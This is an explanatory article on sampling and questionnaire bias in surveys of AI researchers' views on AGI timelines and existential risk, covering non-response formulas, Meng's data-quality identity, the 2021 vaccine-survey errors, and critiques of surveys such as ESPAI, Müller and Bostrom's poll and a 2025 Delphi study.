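# Sampling and questionnaire bias in surveys of AI researchers

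## What a survey of AI researchers samples, and how the sample can mislead

In a survey of AI researchers, people who work on artificial intelligence answer questions, mostly about how soon machines will match human abilities and what good or harm will follow. Journalists, officials and campaigners quote the published results because the people who build a technology seem a sensible group to ask about its future. Two kinds of bias can distort these results. Sampling bias arises when the people who answer hold different opinions from the group they are meant to represent. Questionnaire bias arises when the wording or format of a question, or the respondent's wish to give a respectable answer, changes what people report.

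Two widely quoted survey results give different impressions of how alarmed AI researchers are, though they could both come from the same profession at nearly the same time. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers took the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. Three other questions, which explicitly mentioned extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, had medians of 5% or 10%. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked several thousand researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026)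 reports that only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. One reason the results can differ is that a person may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. Explaining the rest of the difference requires knowing who was invited, who responded, how the questions were worded, whether the answers were candid and when each survey took place.

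### Populations, lists and samples

The target population of a survey is the whole group that its results should describe, such as everyone who does AI research. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers invite people. For a survey of doctors, the two nearly match because most countries license doctors and keep their names, but nobody licenses AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues say they had no existing list to use as a frame, so they built one from people who had written AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues. The two lists overlap, but a specialist who works inside a company and publishes nothing appears on neither. Methodologists call this a coverage error, and handling the invitations more carefully cannot correct it.

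Survey organisers can select respondents in several ways. A convenience sample consists of people they could reach easily, at a conference or through a link on social media, so any given researcher's chance of being included is unknown. A purposive sample is composed deliberately, for example by seeking a fixed mix of countries and career stages. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Xiao-Li Meng (2018) compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred well. Organisers can also invite everyone in the frame, which makes the survey a census of that frame. The 2023 ESPAI, which invited more than 20,000 authors, was closer to a census than to a probability sample.

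The word "representative" doesn't reliably show how a team chose its sample. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Fourteen described their samples as representative, but they used the word in different senses.

The sample also depends on who responds, because invited people can decline. Unit non-response means that an invited person does not take the survey, and item non-response means that a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it. In the 2023 ESPAI, 15% of those contacted took part, 95% of these finished, and over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so nearly all of the loss was unit non-response. For the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started and 5,318 finished. The final dataset held 4,260 responses, and 3,718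 people wrote something in the box about their chief worry. The response rate is the share of eligible invited people who respond, but teams differ in whom they count as having responded. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which corresponds to the people who started. The rate is 3.7% if one counts only the 3,718 who answered the question about their chief worry, which is the source of the 3% figure.

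The London team drew its 99,516 names at random from a corpus with 165,226 authors, so each author had about a three in five chance of an invitation if the draw covered the whole corpus. Nobody knows the chance that a given author, once invited, would answer. A person's chance of ending up in the data is the product of the two, and when more than nine in ten decline, the unknown factor matters far more than the known one. The result is in effect no longer a probability sample. Meng makes the same point about social surveys in general, arguing that a team may begin with a probabilistic design but ends up with data only from those who chose to respond, a choice that sampling theory does not cover. The London team calls its approach "purposive, convenience sampling", which is an odd name for a random draw but a fair description of the outcome.

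In a cross-sectional survey, respondents answer once. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a newly drawn sample at each date, while a panel returns to the same people. The ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, so when its median or average answer changes between two rounds, researchers may have changed their minds, or a different mix of researchers may have answered.

### How non-response biases an average

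Self-selection biases a survey when the decision to take part is correlated with the opinion the survey measures. A low response rate alone need not cause bias. If the people who answered held the same opinions as those who didn't, 500 replies to 10,000 invitations would give a fair picture with some noise.

Statisticians put this in a formula. Give each person on the frame a response propensity *p*, the probability that he or she would answer if invited, and let *y* be the opinion, which may be a number or simply 1 for those who hold a view and 0 for those who do not. Then, approximately,

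bias of the respondents' mean = Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean of *p*

The covariance in the numerator is the average of *p* times *y* over the whole frame, minus the product of their separate averages. It is zero when response and opinion are unrelated, positive when people who hold the view are more likely to respond, and negative when they are less likely to. The denominator is the mean response rate.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 researchers hold some view. They find the topic absorbing and respond at a rate of 30%, which gives 300 responses. The other 9,000 respond at 13.3%, which gives 1,200. The overall response rate is 15%, the same as in the 2023 ESPAI, but 300 of the 1,500 respondents hold the view, or 20%, when the true share is 10%. The formula gives the same ten-percentage-point error. The average of *p* times *y* is 0.03, the product of the averages is 0.015, and the difference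 divided by the average response rate of 0.15 is 0.10.

A simpler version appears in a chapter on surveys of welfare populations from the US National Academies, in which the bias grows with the share of people who don't respond and with how much they differ from those who do. In the invented example, 700 of the 8,500 non-respondents held the view, or 8.2%, compared with 20% of respondents. Multiplying the gap between those percentages by the non-response rate of 0.85 gives the same ten-point bias.

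A higher response rate helps if other things are equal, but they seldom are. If both rates in the example doubled, to 60% and 26.7%, the overall rate would rise to 30%, but the view would still appear at 20%. If a last reminder instead brought in 100 more people who hold the view and 100 who do not, the response rate would rise from 15% to 17%, and the estimate would get worse, at 23.5%. The National Academies warn, in a report on non-response, that extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may increase the bias of some estimates. The survey can also understate the view. If its holders responded at 7.5% and everyone else at 15.8%, the overall rate would again be 15%, but the view would appear at only 5%.

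When people either hold a view or do not, the odds of the view among respondents equal its odds in the population times the ratio of holders' response rate to non-holders' response rate. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 times a ratio of 2.25 give odds of 1 to 4, so 20% of respondents hold the view.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, and the median was 5% only because that share exceeded half. If researchers who held this view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as their colleagues, say at 17.5% against 12.5%, the true share would be just under half and the true median below 5%. This modest difference in response rates is hypothetical. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such bias and found none that would change their results to a large extent. The London figure of 3% would change less in absolute terms. If researchers who worry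 most about existential risk were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 1.5%; if they were half as likely, it would be about 6%. Self-selection of an ordinary size could not make existential risk a common first worry, so most of the gap between the two headline figures must come from the questions.

### Why a larger sample does not remove the error

Most readers expect thousands of answers to settle the matter. Meng shows why they need not, with an identity for the error of an average:

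error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and the opinion, *f* is the share of the population that responded, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people's opinions differ. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

To derive this identity, let *R* be 1 for a person who answered and 0 for everyone else. The respondents' mean is the population average of *R* times *y*, divided by the average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the true mean leaves Cov(*R*, *y*)/*f*, the earlier formula with actual responses in place of propensities. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the expression above. Because the derivation is only algebra, the identity is exact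 and assumes nothing about how people came to respond. It does assume that the recorded answers are what people think; if respondents misstate their views, that is a separate and harder problem.

In the hypothetical example, ρ is about 0.14, the middle factor is 2.38 and σ is 0.3. Their product is about 0.10, or the same ten percentage points.

The number of respondents, *n*, enters the identity only through *f*, the fraction of the population that responded. If the field grew tenfold, to 100,000 researchers with the same response habits, the survey would collect 15,000 answers instead of 1,500, but the view would still appear at 20%. Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√*N* for a population of *N* people, which is why the error of a random sample depends almost entirely on *n* and not on *N*. Nothing about self-selection makes ρ shrink as the population grows.

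The usual margin of error measures how much a result would vary from one random draw to the next, and doesn't account for the people who declined to answer. For a proportion *q* from *n* answers, it is about 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). With 1,500 answers and a result of 20%, the margin is two points either way, so the organisers would report 18% to 22% even if the true figure were 10%. With 15,000 answers, they would report 19.4% to 20.6%. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Grace and colleagues note that the confidence band around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the 2022 band because the sample was larger, not because respondents had come to agree. The band covers only chance variation. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) argues that error bars should show the total error. It adds that a sample of 99% of a population is safe even if somewhat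 biased, but that a sample is not safe merely because it is big.

Meng's own example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large academic election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation this small, the stated preferences of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would have the same average error as a random sample of about 400. By the same calculation, the 1,500 answers in the invented case are as accurate as a random sample of nine.

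The small number of AI researchers is little reassurance that a survey of them is unbiased. Meng's warning does apply more strongly to large populations if the correlation ρ is held fixed, because the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, is √(*N* − 1) times ρ. With ρ at 0.005, that is about 76 standard errors for 231 million voters and only two for the 165,226 authors in the London corpus. But the same difference in response rates produces a larger ρ when a larger share of people respond. With the 2.25-fold difference from the invented case, ρ is about 0.01 when one person in a thousand responds and 0.14 when 15% respond, yet the bias is ten points in both. How unequal the response rates might be is therefore a better guide to a survey's bias than the number of researchers in the world.

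The survey data cannot show whether researchers who responded hold different views from those who did not, because the data include only respondents. Meng uses ρ for the correlation between whether people respond and what their answers would be, and points out that if ρ could be estimated from the sample alone, one could simply subtract the error. Estimating it requires the true value for the whole population from another source. An election provides that value for the polls that preceded it, but no source provides it for AI researchers' beliefs about human extinction.

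### The vaccine surveys of 2021

COVID-19 vaccination allowed an unusually clean test of survey accuracy because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of first doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared those counts with three online surveys that asked US adults about their vaccination between January and May 2021.

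| Survey | Whom the organisers could reach | Usual number of answers | Error in mid-May 2021 | Traits used in weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users, in a daily random draw | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high | Age, gender, state |
| Census Household Pulse | The roughly 81% of listed households with a known email or mobile number | 75,000 a wave | 14 points too high | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size |
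| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel, recruited through a random draw of postal addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | Age, gender, race, education, region, income; party in some waves |

Both big surveys began with random selection. Their errors grew as the vaccination campaign went on, and their confidence intervals were so narrow that they almost never included the true figure. The small survey's intervals included it in ten of eleven waves. By April, the Facebook survey, with a quarter of a million responses a week, gave an estimate about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. Even allowing for a possible 5% error in the official count, the overestimates remained large, at 14 to 20 points in one big survey and 11 to 17 in the other.

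Two of three other small or medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the benchmark, so small size alone does not explain the better result. Bradley and colleagues credit it to recruitment. Ipsos, for instance, lent tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. A later German study, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate among adults under 60. The difference was statistically significant in 29 surveys, 24 of which overestimated the rate. The median absolute error was 9.8 percentage points.

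Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* to an earlier draft of the American paper. They accept that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy. They object that Meng's framework judges a survey only by how well it estimates a population average, whereas they built theirs to detect changes and compare places. On 27 March, close to the survey's worst date, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did, and by early May the survey's ranking agreed closely with the official one. They also object that people may misreport, so the calculated ρ combines sampling error with measurement error.

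The second objection is sound, and the published paper acknowledges that a ρ calculated from the total error includes measurement bias. The small survey also worded its vaccination question differently, so better sampling may not explain all of its advantage. On the first objection, the two sides disagree about whether the bias stays constant, which matters for any repeated survey because a constant bias cancels out when one subtracts last year's figure from this year's. Reinhart and Tibshirani assume that the bias changes slowly, if at all, but Bradley and colleagues found that both big surveys overstated how fast vaccination rose as well as its level. We can't infer the size of the error in any survey of AI researchers from these results, because the population and the type of question are different. But the results do show that even millions of answers don't guarantee an accurate figure.

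### What weighting can repair

The usual remedy is weighting. The organisers compare respondents with the population on traits they know for both, then count answers from under-represented groups more heavily. In another invented example, 10,000 researchers are split equally between two regions. In the first, 16% hold a view and 20% respond to the survey; in the second, 4% hold it and 10% respond. Within each region, people who hold the view are as likely to respond as those who don't. The survey collects 1,000 answers from the first region, 160 of them from people who hold the view, and 500 from the second, 20 of them from people who hold it. The raw result is 12%. Weighting the two regions equally, to match their shares of the population, gives the correct result of 10%.

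Weighting by region works here because, within each region, people who hold the view and people who don't respond at the same rate. It fails when the opinion itself affects whether people respond, which statisticians call non-ignorable non-response. In the earlier example, where enthusiasts responded at 30% and everyone else at 13.3%, weighting by region would still give 20% if enthusiasts were equally common in both regions. The Statistics Canada text *Estimating response probabilities* explains that in such cases the variable of interest is a cause of the response, but every method for estimating response probabilities has to rely on auxiliary information, meaning other things the organisers know.

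The vaccine surveys support this. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake from Two Large Surveys* (2023) describes how the Facebook survey adjusted for non-response and for the absence of people who do not use Facebook, then matched its totals to the population by age and sex within each state. It did not weight on education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse did weight on education and race, but in late May it was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues also weighted one wave of the small survey on only age and gender, to approximate the Facebook scheme. The small survey then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, against 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of the difference between them arose before weighting.

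Weighting makes a sample resemble the population after the responses are in, but only on the traits used to set the weights. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced probability sampling in 1934, made a similar criticism of purposive samples, which resemble the population only on the traits that the organisers thought to match. To generalise from a weighted sample to the population's opinions, one has to argue that, among people alike on those traits, opinion is unrelated to the decision to respond.

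Survey teams can weight AI researchers' responses on only a few traits. The lack of a register limits them further, because a team can weight its respondents to match its own sampling frame but has no totals for the profession as a whole. Some of the traits that correlate with opinion can be looked up. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than respondents with one from North America, and a determined team could find out where many non-respondents studied. They also found that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher chances to extremely bad outcomes. Publication lists don't show how much thought the 85% who didn't respond had given to those risks, and people who had thought more about them might well have been more likely to open the questionnaire.

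## Surveys that recruit through contacts, events and open links

Many surveys of AI opinion cannot be weighted because they have no population to weight towards. Their organisers used convenience samples, questioning a conference audience, writing to people they knew or posting an open form online. The choice of venue can determine much of the result. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The questions differed, but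 the audiences did too, since scientists who think AGI is centuries away seldom attend conferences about building it.

### Four groups and one average

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports both results in a review of earlier polls, then presents a larger survey. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom put four questions to four groups. By high-level machine intelligence they meant a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would, a lower bar than the ESPAI later set under the same name. They asked when such a machine would exist and, if it did, how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be.

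| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
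| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's median, while the other three groups gave medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, although it made up only a fifth of the people invited. The estimates of catastrophe also depend on this mix. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the mean chance of existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%, and the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from about one in three, the figure given in the abstract, to about one in four. Neither set of figures can be called correct without knowing what share of AI experts resembles the Greek association and what share resembles the AGI conferences, and nobody has defined the population of experts needed to work out those shares.

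Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew the two groups with the highest response rates. They attribute the differences partly to this, since conference participants knew who was writing to them and most of the Greek and highly cited researchers probably did not. The letter to the highly cited researchers also said that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Researchers who thought superintelligence a silly subject could therefore tell what kind of book their answers would be used in before they opened the questionnaire.

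One such researcher, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that the questions took it for granted. The invitation had asked people to answer especially if they found the exercise futile, but that is unlikely to persuade someone who believes that answering would lend the exercise credibility.

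Müller and Bostrom tested this objection by picking 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the highly cited authors, and urging them by personal email to respond; three did. The two highly cited authors expected human-level machines sooner than their group's average, while the philosopher's date was earlier than his group's mean and later than its median. Müller and Bostrom say the sample is too small for confident judgment, but that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. Choosing non-respondents at random was a good idea, but its value depended on most of them replying, and the follow-up had a lower response rate than the original survey. The three who replied to a personal request are also unlikely to resemble Dreyfus, whose complaint was about the questions, not a lack of time.

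Müller and Bostrom's medians also leave out sceptics who responded but ticked "never" instead of naming a year. This hardly affects the median year for a 50% chance of machines reaching human level, because only seven people ticked "never" for that question. For the 90% question, 28 of the 170 respondents did. Counting "never" as later than any date would move the 90% median to roughly the 60th percentile of those who named a year, so the published 2075 is too early as a summary of everyone who responded.

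These problems affect the comparison between groups less than they affect the overall average. In 2012 and 2013, people at AGI conferences gave existential catastrophe a mean probability three or four times as high as the Greek researchers or the highly cited researchers did. Non-response within each group may have widened or narrowed that gap, but there is no reason to think it explains the entire difference.

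### Whether mixing groups can produce a correlation

Mixing groups in a sample can distort the relationships between answers as well as the averages. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and reported that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where he was then working. The fellowship supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. He estimates a response rate of 10% and warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

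Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People familiar with safety concepts were more likely to hold the second view. For example, knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

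But safety researchers know the vocabulary of their own field, and they chose that field because the risks worried them. If a sample contains a few of them alongside many other researchers, familiarity and concern will be correlated even if the two have nothing to do with each other among safety researchers or among everyone else. In a mixture of two groups with no relation inside either, the covariance is

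covariance = *s*(1 − *s*) × (difference in familiarity) × (difference in belief)

where *s* is the share of the sample that belongs to one of the groups. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's respondents. On a five-point scale they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry researchers together averaged about 3.33. Across the whole sample, 37% knew at least a little about instrumental convergence. Assume that every safety researcher did, which leaves about 31% of the others. The covariance is then 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.69 × (−1.76), or about −0.10. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.48 and 1.19, gives a correlation of −0.17.

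So pooling alone could produce most of the reported −0.23. This calculation treats familiarity as yes or no, while Field used five levels, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable, but a similar check on another of his results points the same way. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. About 23% of the sample counted as familiar. If all the safety researchers did, they made up about two-fifths of that group, and their average score on the switch-off statement was too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If the other three-fifths had agreed at the same 41% rate as everyone else, about 25% of the familiar group would have agreed. The ten-point difference between that and the reported 15% corresponds to two or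 three people.

Every average in the column for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so the column probably covers only seven people. Calculating the correlation between familiarity and concern among the academics alone, who were about two-thirds of the sample, would show whether the two are related in people who didn't enter the field out of concern.

Pooling the three groups does less to explain the two clusters. By the same method, the differences between safety researchers, academics and industry researchers produce a correlation of only about 0.14 between thinking risks are overstated and thinking we can always switch a system off. Field linked two beliefs only when their correlation reached 0.25, so people within the same line of work must also have divided along these lines. The mix of groups also doesn't account for his finding that 77% thought technical researchers should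 be concerned about catastrophic risks, since academics averaged 3.95 out of 5 on that statement and industry researchers 3.71. His data don't show whether the nine in ten who ignored the email would have agreed.

### An audience that chose its subject

Selection is most visible when people come to an event because of its topic. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares report the audience's views in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after the event. Only eight described themselves as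 faculty or academic researchers, in any subject, so the survey covered a public audience rather than AI researchers.

Before the talk, the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from one in the 2023 ESPAI, which had a median of 5%. Self-selection is an obvious reason for the gap, but Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, offered seven ranges where the ESPAI had asked for a number, and ran their survey more than two years later.

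Their question about priorities allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same wording as earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Wording can't explain this difference, though the passage of time may explain some of it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same mechanism among specialists, saying that people who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

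The change in answers during the evening is stronger evidence than their level, because the same 89 people completed both questionnaires and a different mix of respondents cannot explain it. Twenty-nine moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The cause remains somewhat uncertain. Nobody answered twice without hearing the talk, 40 people who filled in the first form had no matching second one, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after listening to the speaker.

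Familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with people's estimates before the talk, which seems to contradict Field. The difference may come from who attended. People who had never heard the arguments and weren't concerned had little reason to spend an evening on them, so the newcomers who came may have been more worried than most. This kind of selection can hide a correlation that exists in the wider population. Pooling different groups can also mislead, by producing a correlation that is absent within each group.

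### Experts who put themselves forward

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run from September to November 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. The researchers recruited through four channels: emails to a database they had compiled, nominations by participants, a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and outreach through professional networks. They tracked only the first two channels, through which 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 therefore came through the form or the networks. No response rate exists for them, and one would be hard to define for the public form because nobody can count the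 people who saw it and did not respond.

This would not have been a survey of AI researchers even if everyone had responded. To qualify, participants needed either two years in a relevant post, such as a job at an AI laboratory or safety organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A university computer vision specialist with no interest in policy would often have met neither requirement. Participants rated severity only for the risks they considered themselves expert in, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Saeri and colleagues warn that self-nominated experts may worry more than others and that people may be especially concerned about their own speciality.

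The survey's data hint at how much it matters that only the relevant specialists rated severity. All respondents, whatever their expertise, could also name three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these picks but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. This suggests the specialists were, if anything, less alarmed about this risk than the group as a whole, though the two questions differ enough to allow other explanations.

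In the best-known result, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The mean estimate for dangerous capabilities in AI systems was 21.5% (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). As with the vaccine surveys, the interval covers only chance variation. It is also harder to interpret in a Delphi study because participants have seen each other's views by the last round.

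These difficulties affect a comparison less when the same people answer under both conditions. When the experts imagined that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%, and the severity they expected fell for all 24 risks. A panel of unusually worried people may give estimates that are too high on both questions and still provide useful evidence about which risks they think precautions would reduce.

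### How "respondents" become "researchers"

Readers mostly learn about these surveys from headlines, which tend to omit how participants were recruited and sometimes how the outcome was defined. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". The Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, so a cyberattack that caused $150 billion in losses and no deaths would have qualified.

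The same thing happened to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, whose results reached the press in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, changed the respondents to "most AI researchers" and current approaches to "language models". The news agency AFP also covered the survey, in a story by Tom Barfield. One outlet that carried the story ran a photo caption saying that respondents doubted the "scaling up" of large language models, while the caption in The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) kept "current approaches". Replacing "current approaches" with "language models" matters because a person may expect little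 from larger language models but a good deal from existing methods in combination.

The change from "respondents" to "researchers" matters more. To apply the 76% figure from 475 respondents to the whole profession, one needs to know who received the questionnaire, how many did not answer, and whether they were as sceptical as those who did. A society's members may differ from the wider field in age, country and speciality, and the members who answer its survey on the future of research may differ from those who don't. The result is good evidence that several hundred people in the field doubted the approach at that time, which was enough to contradict any claim that all experts agreed with company leaders' optimistic forecasts.

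The news site Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be. The gap between the 52.4% and the AAAI's 76% is too large for chance alone, but it doesn't show that doubt faded in the year and a half between the surveys. AAAI respondents judged how likely scaling was to succeed, while Cybernews asked whether a breakthrough was necessary, and the two surveys reached different people. In Field's survey, 27% agreed that existing paradigms can produce AGI, but this figure doesn't help establish a trend either, because it comes from a third question and another set of volunteers.

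The Cybernews poll counted anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including preprints, as eligible. The London team's corpus alone holds 165,226 authors who might qualify. How much the 103 respondents can show about this group depends on how Cybernews found them and how many others declined, neither of which can be inferred from the eligibility rule. The 22.3% who said that AGI already exists were 23 people. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of eight points either way on that figure.

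The poll also came at a tense moment. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* connects its results with the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had warned of human extinction. News of that kind can change researchers' opinions, and it can also affect which of them answer a journalist's questionnaire. Nearly 40% of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and about a quarter preferred the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes the poll to suggest that unease about the pace of AI is "no longer confined" to a small group of safety campaigners. That claim implies a change over time, which a single poll can't show. It would also need evidence that safety campaigners and their sympathisers weren't especially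 likely to respond.

### What convenience samples are good for

A convenience sample can show that an opinion exists and what reasons people give for it, because one articulate respondent is enough. Dreyfus's refusal revealed a real weakness in the Oxford questionnaire, which asked for dates from people who rejected its premise. Field based his nine statements on 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. In the open comments, his respondents raised objections that a list of probabilities would have missed. One said the most pressing danger was companies using AI unethically, not an evil AI. Another complained that a forecast of rapid progress had just extended a line on a graph. The written reasons in the Delphi study are useful in the same way. These responses don't show how common an objection is, but researchers could use them to write questions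 for a later survey with a proper sample.

Randomised comparisons also work in samples of volunteers, because random assignment means the groups differ only by chance before they read, however unrepresentative the sample is. Field randomly assigned his respondents to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article as a baseline, and found no clear difference in how far their opinions moved. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With opinions as widely spread as theirs were, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.7 of a point on the five-point scale between the final answers of two such groups. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a modest change of opinion, though it could have detected a very large one.

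An effect measured among volunteers may also be larger or smaller in other people. At the Harvard event, 60% of those who knew little about the topic raised their estimates of the risk, and the average estimate in that group rose by 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal about it, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The overall average rise of six points therefore depends on who was in the audience. An audience of AI researchers might have raised their estimates by less, or lowered them, but ten self-described experts are too few to show which.

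These samples show little about what share of a profession holds a view, beyond a lower limit on the number of people who hold it. To estimate the share, the organisers would have to start from a list of people they did not choose for their interest in the subject, then find out who on that list declined to answer.

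## Surveys that invite authors from publication records

Survey teams can use conference proceedings and online archives to list researchers without selecting them for their interest in AI's future. The ESPAI, the London survey and several smaller studies start from such a list. The teams differ in whose papers they count, how they find addresses, what they offer people for answering and which answers they keep.

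### From a list of papers to a set of answers

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues began with everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the leading machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR; the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). This gave them about 21,800 names. Such a list counts each person once, whether they are a professor with ten papers or a student who helped with one.

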